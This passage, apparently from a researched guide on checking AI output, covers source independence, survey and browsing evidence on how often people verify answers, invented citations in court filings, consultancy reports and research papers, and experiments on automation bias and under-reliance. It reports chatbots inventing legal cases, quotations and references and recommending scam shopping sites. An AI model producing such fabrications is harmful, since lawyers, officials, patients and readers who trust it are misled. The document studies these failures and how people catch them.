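4. Read the primary source, and find it without relying on the chatbot's link. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, describes a test in which risky shopping sites, some of them impersonating real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

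The source count is the number of separate origins that had direct access to the fact. Even separate origins may share data or equipment. The Pew researchers and Visokay and colleagues worked separately, but both used Common Crawl and the Open Pangram detector. Even if their estimates had agreed, a fault in the detector could have made both wrong. Visokay and colleagues reduced this risk by running a second detector on the English pages.

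### An example: the disease that did not exist

In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing one's eyes. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the team uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review. Within weeks, major AI systems were describing the condition as real (Mind Matters). ChatGPT might suggest it to someone with sore eyes and pink eyelids (Smithsonian Magazine). Three researchers in India then cited the preprints as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted their paper (*'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*).

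Before the retraction, a checker could have found two preprints, a journal article and several chatbots that all treated bixonimania as real. All of them traced back to one team, which had never observed the disease. That team wrote both preprints and made up the name, so any page that used the name must have got it from the team's work, directly or indirectly. The journal article relied on the preprints, and the chatbots had never examined a patient, so neither was a separate source for the condition.

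Reading the original papers would have been even quicker. They included the statement "this entire paper is made up" and an acknowledgement of a professor at "The Starfleet Academy".

The news that bixonimania is fake also spread from one report in *Nature*. Tangermann, Mind Matters and *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* all drew on it, so they are not three independent confirmations. That matters much less here, because the report's account came from the people who invented the disease.

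### When one primary source is enough

A single primary source is better than any number of secondary ones when the document settles the claim. The text of a regulation settles its wording, and a company's published accounts settle what profit it reported. Ten news articles about the accounts don't make the reported figure more certain, and they may introduce mistakes.

A primary source needs a second source to support it when the claim is about something outside the document. A company's accounts establish what profit it reported, but an auditor has to examine other records to find out whether it made that profit. One laboratory's report is the best evidence of what that laboratory measured, but a second laboratory's measurement would help show whether the result was right. A second source is needed more when the first has an interest in the answer or does not fully explain its methods.

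NewsGuard's 33% figure is an example. The company's report is the primary source for it, and better evidence of what NewsGuard found than the many articles that repeated the figure. But NewsGuard sells reliability ratings for news sites, and its report did not include the full set of questions or the rules for scoring answers. Only a second test, with some of the same questions and some new ones, showed how much the result could depend on the questions asked.

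## How people check AI output in practice, and what gets past them

In surveys, most people say they check AI output at least some of the time, but browsing records suggest that people seldom open the sources an AI cites. Lawyers, consultants, officials and journal editors have also missed false claims they were supposed to catch.

### What people say they do

In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. They asked in one question whether people check AI results, and if so why and how. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who always do, and 24% said they check rarely or never.

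The 75% covers very different kinds of checking. A quarter of all respondents mentioned comparing the output with other sources, such as a search engine, another website or the links the AI had given. The true share may be higher, because people answered briefly and in their own words. Others said they read through the output for anything that seemed off, or reviewed its grammar and tone, but neither check would reveal that 28.0 is the wrong heat content for coal coke.

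About 11% of respondents said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues warn that such users may skip the check when the errors are hard to spot. Some respondents checked at first and stopped once they trusted the AI. Stopping is reasonable if their early checks were thorough, but someone who only glances at the output will come to trust it whether or not it contains errors.

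Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* that workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, while those more confident in themselves reported more. Their survey covered 319 people who used AI at least once a week and 936 examples of their work, according to Campus Technology (2025). It can't show whether the confidence or the difference in critical thinking came first, and people may be more confident in the AI on easy tasks that need less scrutiny.

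In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) asked scientists who write code to describe one recent task they had used AI for and how they decided the result was acceptable. They analysed 506 accounts, nearly all from the United States.

| How researchers judged the AI's code | Share of accounts, % |
|---|---|
| Ran it | 53 |
| Inspected the output | 23 |
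| Read the code | 19 |
| Looked at a plot or other image | 16 |
| Consulted documentation or published work | 9 |
| Compared it with a known result | 8 |
| Used automated tests | 3 |
| Asked another person | 2 |

Running a program will show whether it crashes, but a script that silently drops half the rows of a dataset can run without crashing. Comparing its output with a known result would be more likely to expose that error, but few researchers in a survey by O'Brien and colleagues mentioned doing so. More may do it, since the survey counted only what people wrote down. In the same survey, 34% said they regularly use code review and 29% said they regularly use unit tests, which check small parts of a program automatically.

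The researchers' confidence in their own checking was not reliably related to the methods they described. It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI and in their ability to do the task alone. When a colleague says they have checked something, that is therefore weak evidence of how well they checked it, and asking what they did is more useful.

### How often people open the sources

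Browsing records avoid the errors that arise when people misremember or flatter themselves. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) followed 900 US adults through March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits to those results pages.

They also clicked on ordinary results less often, in 8% of visits with an overview and 15% without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with an overview, compared with 16% without one. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for query type and individual habits, but the records can't establish that the overviews caused them.

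*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) used a much larger set of US desktop records, from October 2024 to July 2025. People visited an outside site from 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Nearly three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from it to an outside site in all ten months.

*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) gives click rates for the written reports of an AI tool for scientists. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) describes a user study of several chatbots, in which participants clicked on ChatGPT's sources most often.

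| Records | What counted | Rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Clicks on a source cited in an AI Overview, per visit | 1 |
| Scientific research tool | Average click rate on links in written reports | 4–6 |
| Shi and colleagues | ChatGPT sessions with a visit to an outside site | 5 |
| User study of chatbots | Clicks on ChatGPT's source links | about 12 |

Readers may have checked an answer even when the click rate is low. They may have known the answer already or run a new search, and many ChatGPT sessions involve no web search, so they have no sources to open. Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three links in each overview. But many of the clicks were not checks, because people often follow a link to buy something or read further.

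In the scientific tool's records, readers do not seem to have used the links to look for errors. They clicked more on reports that a model had rated high quality (5.5%) than on those it had rated low quality (3.8%). If they had clicked because they doubted what they read, we would expect the reverse.

These records are compatible with the survey because they show how often people check, while the survey shows how many people say they do. Someone who asks 100 questions and opens a source for one of them can truthfully say that they check sometimes. The records are the better guide to whether a particular claim has been checked, and they suggest assuming that it has not.

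### Invented cases in court

The best-documented failures are in court filings, because opposing lawyers have a reason to look up every case and judges often explain in writing what went wrong. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, calls fake citations the best-known mistake of AI in legal work.

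Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases from around the world. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

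The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. Delays in finding cases could also explain part of the fall. The 2026 figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but the database held only 712 at the end of 2025. Charlotin has therefore probably added more than 200 older cases since then, and the counts for recent quarters are likely to grow too.

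Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks. They usually have no colleague to review a draft, so the opponent or the judge is the first to check it independently. Asking these litigants to check again may not help. Charlotin lists an Indiana case in which the court let a litigant file a "Case Law Verification Index", and the index contained more invented material.

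Lawyers at large firms have more checks available. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading US law firm, apologised to a bankruptcy judge for a motion containing AI errors. The motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed several authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek. The firm's policy required lawyers to verify anything an AI produced, but they had not followed it. The firm did carry out its general review of legal citations, but the review missed the errors (*Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*), which the opposing law firm found.

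The other side's lawyers had a different motive and had not helped write the motion, so they were a more independent check than a second reader at the same firm. But they reviewed the motion only after it had reached the court.

*AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor in Britain cited a non-existent case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search, and reported that two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". Searching for the judgment in a law library or database would have shown that the case did not exist.

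Corrections can fail too. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that his filing contained invented quotations from real cases. He removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. Masnick (2026) reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, replaced a brief containing fake cases with one that contained more of them. When a reviewer finds one invented citation, the rest of the document needs a fresh check.

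Judges make these mistakes too. Charlotin's database includes a November 2025 decision in which Colombia's Supreme Court quashed an order because a judge had relied on false quotations, apparently from an AI.

### Reports for clients and governments

No opposing lawyer checks a consultancy report, so errors may stay in it until an outsider happens to notice. In 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government on the country's welfare compliance system. The report cited academic works that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte delivered it with those errors, and the government department published it. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, became suspicious when he saw that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, which most readers would not have found odd.

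In June 2026, Hale's *A major KPMG report on AI* reported that a publication by another large consultancy was full of AI hallucinations. The article also carried a warning from GPTZero, which sells AI-detection tools, about a rise in invented citations. GPTZero has a commercial interest in the problem, but anyone can check whether a cited work exists.

In May 2025, a US presidential commission published a report on children's health that cited several non-existent studies. Reporters at the news site NOTUS discovered this by looking up the references and contacting the supposed authors. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI-generated text or citations embarrassed governments.

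### Invented references in research papers

Research papers pass through more formal checks than most documents. Co-authors read the draft, preprint servers screen submissions, and journals send papers to editors and expert reviewers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many invented references get through these checks.

Researchers searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references fail such a search because of misprints or missing records, so the researchers used the failure rate before language models became common as a baseline and attributed the later excess to AI. They estimate that four large collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

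In August 2025, invented references made up between 0.2% and 0.4% of all references in three of the four collections, and 1.9% in the fourth, SSRN, which holds working papers in social science and law. Many papers contained just one or a few invented references among mostly genuine ones. If a paper has 40 references and one is invented, a reviewer who looks up 5 of them will find it only one time in eight.

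Zhao and colleagues then tested two of the checks. The first was moderation at arXiv, a preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science. Invented references were 4.5 times as common in rejected papers as in accepted ones, but an estimated 78.8% of all invented references still got through. Moderators don't systematically audit reference lists, so they probably stopped most of the rest by rejecting papers for other problems.

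The second check was journal publication. The researchers examined 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references and were later published, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Authors, editors and reviewers could have caught most of the invented references by searching for their titles. Journals may do better overall, because the comparison leaves out papers that they rejected.

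Papers with more authors had lower rates of invented references. Additional co-authors may catch more of them, but bigger teams could also differ in experience or in how they use AI. In most collections, papers with invented references had senior authors who had published far less before 2023 than the senior authors on similar papers.

Invented references are also becoming harder to detect by searching. When several papers cite the same non-existent work, Google Scholar can create an entry for it, and a reader who finds the entry may conclude that the work is real. Readers can avoid this mistake by trying to open the work itself. Zhao and colleagues' method accepted a title if Google Scholar consistently showed several papers citing it, so it would have missed some invented references. This is one reason their estimate is probably too low.

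### Why known failures don't give a catch rate

Public cases can't be used to calculate how often a check catches false claims, because they don't show how many it caught or how many it missed. For example, judges don't write decisions about invented cases that a lawyer found and deleted from a draft, or about ones that nobody noticed.

The public record of invented citations would look the same whether lawyers caught half of them or nearly all. Suppose 1,000 reach the courts and come to light. If lawyers had already removed 1,000 others from their drafts, their catch rate would be 50%. If they had removed 99,000, it would be 99%, or about 91% if another 9,000 had reached the courts unnoticed.

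The count also depends on whether a failure leaves a record. An analysis of Charlotin's data by CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, left out a lawyer whom judges had questioned about hallucinations at a hearing, because the court had not yet issued a written opinion. Charlotin's coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. Courts may appear to have a worse problem than consultancies only because more people examine what lawyers file.

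Even when an error is found, it can be unclear whether AI caused it. In December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a brief whose author said she had not used generative AI to write the section containing them. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the court did not determine where the citations came from, but a commercial tracker listed the case as an AI incident. The barrister Matthew Lee's list of British cases reached 100 in October 2026, but that total includes both confirmed and suspected cases (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

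Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. That may well be true, but we can't infer much from it about how carefully lawyers check. Zhao and colleagues could estimate how much got through only because they had papers that moderators had rejected, and both the earlier and later versions of published papers. Without such records, researchers need experiments with a known number of errors.

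### Legal duties to check

Lawyers had a duty to check their citations long before chatbots existed. In US federal civil cases, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that lawyers who use AI must verify its output to a degree that suits the task. In June 2025, the High Court in London warned that lawyers who cite fake cases could face contempt proceedings. The Nebraska court held that the duty to verify applies whether or not a lawyer uses AI.

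Some courts have made the duty more explicit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule that requires filers to verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Both checks are still needed with specialist legal software. The library cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which leading AI legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

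There is little evidence on whether such duties work. Rule 11 was already in force when the known cases multiplied in 2025. Courts have responded with anything from a warning to an order for $28,000 in fines and costs, and the number of new cases appears to have fallen in 2026. AI models improved over the same period, and more lawyers probably used them, since Hicks cites a survey in which the share of law firms' summer associates using AI at work rose from 80% to 96% in a year. Case counts alone therefore don't show how much of the apparent drop is due to penalties and how much to better software.

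A certification also records only that someone has promised to check. The lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell had a professional duty and a written policy to follow, but they still didn't open the cases. A requirement to provide a copy of each cited decision, with the relevant passage marked, would be harder to meet without looking at the decision, though it would take longer.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without enough scrutiny. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and legal research by judges. The article would generally not cover a lawyer or consultant who drafts a document with an ordinary chatbot.

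For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Some police, border and asylum uses are exempt. A blurred photograph of someone who closely resembles the suspect may still mislead both checkers.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts, so nobody can yet measure their effect on how many errors people catch.

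## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

To measure reviewers' catch rate, researchers usually prepare a set of AI answers and make some of them wrong on purpose. People review the set, and the researchers compare each decision with the answer key.

### How the experiments work

A good experiment counts false alarms as well as catches, because a reviewer who rejected every answer would catch all the planted errors but be useless. If a new procedure raises the catch rate from 40% to 60% but also raises the false alarm rate from 10% to 30%, the reviewers may have become more suspicious without getting better at telling true claims from false ones.

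Experiments also need a comparison group that does the same task without AI. If reviewers accept 60% of the wrong answers, some of them would probably have made the same mistakes alone, and only a comparison group can show how many. Some studies instead compare wrong advice with right advice, or advice labeled as AI with advice labeled as human, but this can't show whether people would have done better alone.

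Most of these experiments test for automation bias, which can lead people to accept a wrong suggestion or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. The opposite failure is under-reliance, in which people reject or discount correct advice.

### An assistant that is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. The participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

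Participants with AI access could consult or ignore a chatbot on the same screen. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 worked alone. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly.

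The 79.8% overstates how many people the chatbot misled, because its wrong answers were ones people tend to reach on their own, and people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. The 14-point fall in accuracy, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a better measure of the harm. That figure includes puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot, so the harm when they did open it was probably greater.

Even so, the chatbot was useful on balance. It raised accuracy by 25 points when it was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way at any error rate, access would reduce their average accuracy only if the chatbot was wrong more than about 64% of the time. Access also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not detectably less confident.

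The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. The rates below come from the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.

| Experiment and condition | Catch rate, % | False alarm rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20.2 | 7.3 |
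| Second, no time limit | 25.4 | 19.7 |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 20.0 | 12.4 |
| Third, rewards and feedback | 42.3 | 7.8 |

With 30 seconds per puzzle, people rejected right answers about as often as wrong ones. Some of these rejections may have come from people who ran out of time, and the time limit had no statistically reliable effect on how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

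Rewards and feedback more than doubled the catch rate and lowered the false alarm rate, so people had become better at judging the answers, not just more suspicious. They still followed 58% of the wrong answers. Part of the improvement came from general effort, because the same treatment raised accuracy on a puzzle without AI from 42% to 64%. The experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback. People who check real claims seldom learn straight away whether they were right, so if most of the improvement came from the feedback, it will be hard to reproduce outside a laboratory.

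In the first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI also had 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer.

### Checking figures against a table

The puzzles had no source to consult, but *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) put the source on the same screen as the claim, which is closer to ordinary fact-checking. The study showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure supposedly from an AI, such as 533 for a company's indirect emissions in 2020, and participants had to decide whether it was correct. The study measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

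The catch rate depended heavily on the type of error:

| Planted error | Catch rate, % |
|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented number | 82 |
| Real number from the wrong year or category | about 77 |
| Number that broke the rules for what to count | 31 |

People could find the first two types of error by comparing numbers. To find the third, they had to understand the rules, which were on the screen throughout. Judging one correct figure, for the phone company BlackBerry, also required understanding emissions accounting, and 79% of people wrongly flagged it as an error. A single average catch rate would hide these differences, and a team whose AI mostly makes conceptual mistakes should expect to catch far fewer than one whose AI mostly mistypes numbers.

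Participants spent about as long on the incorrect figures (54 seconds) as on the correct ones (55 seconds). Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants nor making the first three figures all correct or all incorrect had a clear effect on accuracy. Beck and colleagues had no group that extracted the figures without AI, so they can't say how many mistakes came from the AI's suggestions and how many from the difficulty of the tables.

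Participants who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors than those who liked it, but they rejected more correct figures. They were more accurate overall, in a test where more than half of the figures were wrong. The advantage could disappear with a better AI. Take two invented reviewers:

| Reviewer | Catch rate, % | False alarm rate, % | Judged correctly when 4 in 7 are wrong, % | Judged correctly when 1 in 20 is wrong, % |
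|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 75 | 35 | 71 | 66 |
| Trusting | 60 | 20 | 69 | 79 |

The sceptical reviewer catches more errors in both cases. When errors are uncommon, however, most of the claims that reviewer rejects are true.

### The same mistake under two labels

Reviewers who miss an AI's mistake might also have missed it if a colleague had made it. To test this, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to mark a student's exercise that already had a score of 5 out of 10, telling some that the score came from a colleague and others that it came from an algorithm. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were right. The 5 was too harsh for some teachers' exercises, which had four right answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the rest, which had one right answer and deserved a 2.

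The researchers measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away.

| Existing score | Average gap under a colleague's label | Average gap under an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient | 1.9 | 1.8 |

After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the gap for harsh scores was 0.30 points, or 22%, larger under the AI label. They detected no difference for lenient scores, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so the study could have missed an equally large effect there.

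The label mattered less than the existing score. Whoever they thought had given that score, teachers ended up 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair mark, about half or more of the original 3-point error. The checklist made the right mark fairly easy to work out, so they were unlikely to have missed it for lack of information. Because every teacher saw a score, the study can't show what they would have given without one.

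The label effect on harsh scores appeared among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, and was too small to detect among the others. The differences between these groups are uncertain. Still, the results are no reason to think that people comfortable with technology make better reviewers of AI.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical experiments test people with years of training in the task. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an early one, in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, along with suggestions from a supposed AI system. In the main set, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20% correctly, the moderately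 experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many they would have got wrong without them. A fall from 80% to 20% is probably too large for difficult cases alone to explain.

Later trials used language models instead of the simulated system. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had all taken a course on using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The group whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73% on average, while the group with error-free recommendations scored 85%. Some of that gap may reflect help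 from correct advice rather than harm from wrong advice, because no group worked without AI. Even so, the course evidently did not fully protect doctors from being misled by wrong advice.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 28 doctors five cases each of rare blood diseases. The doctors diagnosed each case alone as a baseline, again after seeing a language model's ten most likely diagnoses, and a third time after reading the model's reasoning. The model made less experienced doctors more accurate overall and had no significant effect on specialists. When its list left out the right diagnosis, the doctors' answers often failed to improve and sometimes got worse, and reading the reasoning did not correct them.

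In the closest medical test to checking AI-written text, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained an inaccuracy or a potentially harmful omission. According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors (65% to 75%) failed to deal adequately with each error. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

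The doctors sent only 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any changes. In many cases, therefore, a doctor edited the draft but left the error in. An organisation that counts edits as evidence of review would overestimate how much checking took place.

### Doctors who rely on AI too little

In other experiments, people gave correct advice too little weight. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to GPT-4 helped doctors diagnose written cases. Sánchez gives the scores as 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so doctors would have done much better by copying its answers.

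The most detailed evidence comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), in which 227 professional radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without an AI system's estimate of how likely each condition was. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, the average distance between their estimates and the AI's fell by 18%, but their average accuracy did not improve.

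The average combined two opposite effects. Radiologists did better with AI when its predictions were confident that a condition was absent, and worse when they were uncertain. The second result is surprising because extra information, used correctly, never worsens performance on average.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence. The odds of a condition are the chance that it is present divided by the chance that it is absent. A likelihood ratio says how many times more likely a particular AI score is when the condition is present than when it is absent. For the radiologists in the study, the model takes this form:

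log(final odds) = log(odds from own reading) + b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI score)

When b is 1, the radiologist gives the AI its proper weight. A b above 1 is automation bias as Agarwal and colleagues define it, and a b below 1 is automation neglect. The likelihood ratio should reflect only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading, because both readings come from the same X-ray and the radiologist has already counted some of the AI's evidence.

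Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of pneumonia at 50%, which is odds of 1. The AI's score, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 4. The radiologist gives it half its proper weight (b = 0.5), so the odds rise to 2 and the estimate to 67%. Whether that is too low or too high depends on what the AI noticed:

| What the AI score reflects | Correct estimate, % | Radiologist's estimate, % |
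|---|---|---|
| Something the radiologist had not seen | 80 | 67 |
| Only the shadow the radiologist had already seen | 50 | 67 |

The same habit makes the radiologist follow the AI too little in one case and too much in the other. In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists underweighted the AI and wrongly treated its view as independent of their own. The second error is the same as counting two correlated checks as independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that the best way to combine people with AI depends on this correlation as well as on the AI's accuracy.

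The radiology study has two limits as evidence about factual claims. The researchers took the majority opinion of five specialists as the truth, although their results held up under several other definitions. The AI also gave probabilities for a fixed list of conditions, and a chatbot's fluent prose may affect people differently.

### The fact-checking experiment

The radiology result could have been specific to doctors. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a similar online experiment in which people judged whether statements were true, with an AI's estimate of the probability that they were. In the second round, the researchers planned to have 2,000 people assess eight claims under each of several conditions, which differed in what the AI told them.

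Participants again gave the AI too little weight. In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), Moehring said that people sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. When the AI was very confident, people who could see its estimate did worse than the AI alone.

Radiologists gave the AI too little weight mostly because they undervalued it, while the fact-checkers did so mostly because they overvalued their own information. The fact-checkers also put in less effort when the AI was confident, so a person can work less hard because of the AI and still give it too little weight.

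Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky calculated that it was best to accept the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and send the remaining claims to people. Also showing those people the AI's estimates added negligible benefit. This division only works if the AI's confidence is reliable, but language models' confidence is often unreliable.

An earlier study, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), also found little benefit from showing people accurate AI verdicts. The model correctly identified 90% of false political headlines, but seeing its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas seeing fact-checks written by people did.

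### Whether the findings conflict

Studies of automation bias and studies of under-reliance seem to conflict, much of it because the former look at what people do when the AI is wrong and the latter at what they do when it is right. Shaw and Nave's first experiment found both failures. People followed most of the wrong answers the AI gave them, but they also got 29% of the puzzles wrong when the AI would have answered correctly, largely because they had not asked it.

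People may also give more weight to an AI when they have no answer of their own. Radiologists form an opinion when they look at an X-ray, as do people who read a political headline, but someone who asks a chatbot to solve a puzzle may not have tried it yet. This would explain why Yu and colleagues' model influenced less experienced doctors but not specialists. But no experiment here tested the explanation directly, and the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment followed wrong suggestions even though they could see the mammograms.

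*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) measured both failures among teams of skilled quiz players. The teams failed to adopt correct AI advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and switched from a correct answer to a wrong AI one in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially right. Both rates are far lower than those in the medical experiments, so heavy reliance on wrong answers is not inevitable.

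The teams did much worse when one AI agreed with their mistake, failing to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time. A person can therefore reject a second AI's correct answer when the first AI shares the person's error. Teams that were better at answering questions were not consistently better at using AI, and one of the strongest relied on it too little.

The form of the advice also affects how much people rely on it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that people checking claims relied too much on a model's explanations when these were convincing but wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), verdicts and confidence scores led to over-reliance, while search results and quoted evidence did not.

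Expertise in the subject seems to protect people somewhat. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, found that those with more training were much less prone to automation bias, though the sample is too small to say by how much. But the teachers left a large part of an obvious error in place despite their expertise. Experts probably miss fewer errors than novices, but they may still miss many.

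### When errors are rare

AI errors were common in most of these experiments. The AI was wrong in 4 of the 18 patient messages, about half of Shaw and Nave's puzzles, and all of Goulas and colleagues' scores. By contrast, a reviewer of a good model's output may see dozens of true claims for each false one.

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, who asked people to find a target among other objects. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

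If claim reviewers had the same miss rates, the effect on 1,000 claims would be:

| False claims in 1,000 | Miss rate, % | False claims that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7 | 35 |
| 100 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 30 | 3 |

A more accurate model would still leave fewer false claims in use, even though reviewers would catch a smaller share of them. But the benefit would be smaller than the drop in the model's error rate suggests. In this example, the number of false claims falls 50-fold, but the number reviewers miss falls only about 12-fold. Someone who measured a 7% miss rate in a test full of errors and applied it to the last row would expect reviewers to miss fewer than one false claim.

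The effect also appears among professionals doing real work. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013) inserted mammograms with known diagnoses into the normal workload of a breast-screening practice with 14 radiologists. Even with the extra cases, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. No radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers, compared with 12% when six of them read the same cases in a test where half showed cancer. During the normal screening work, they were accountable for their decisions and believed the patients were waiting for results.

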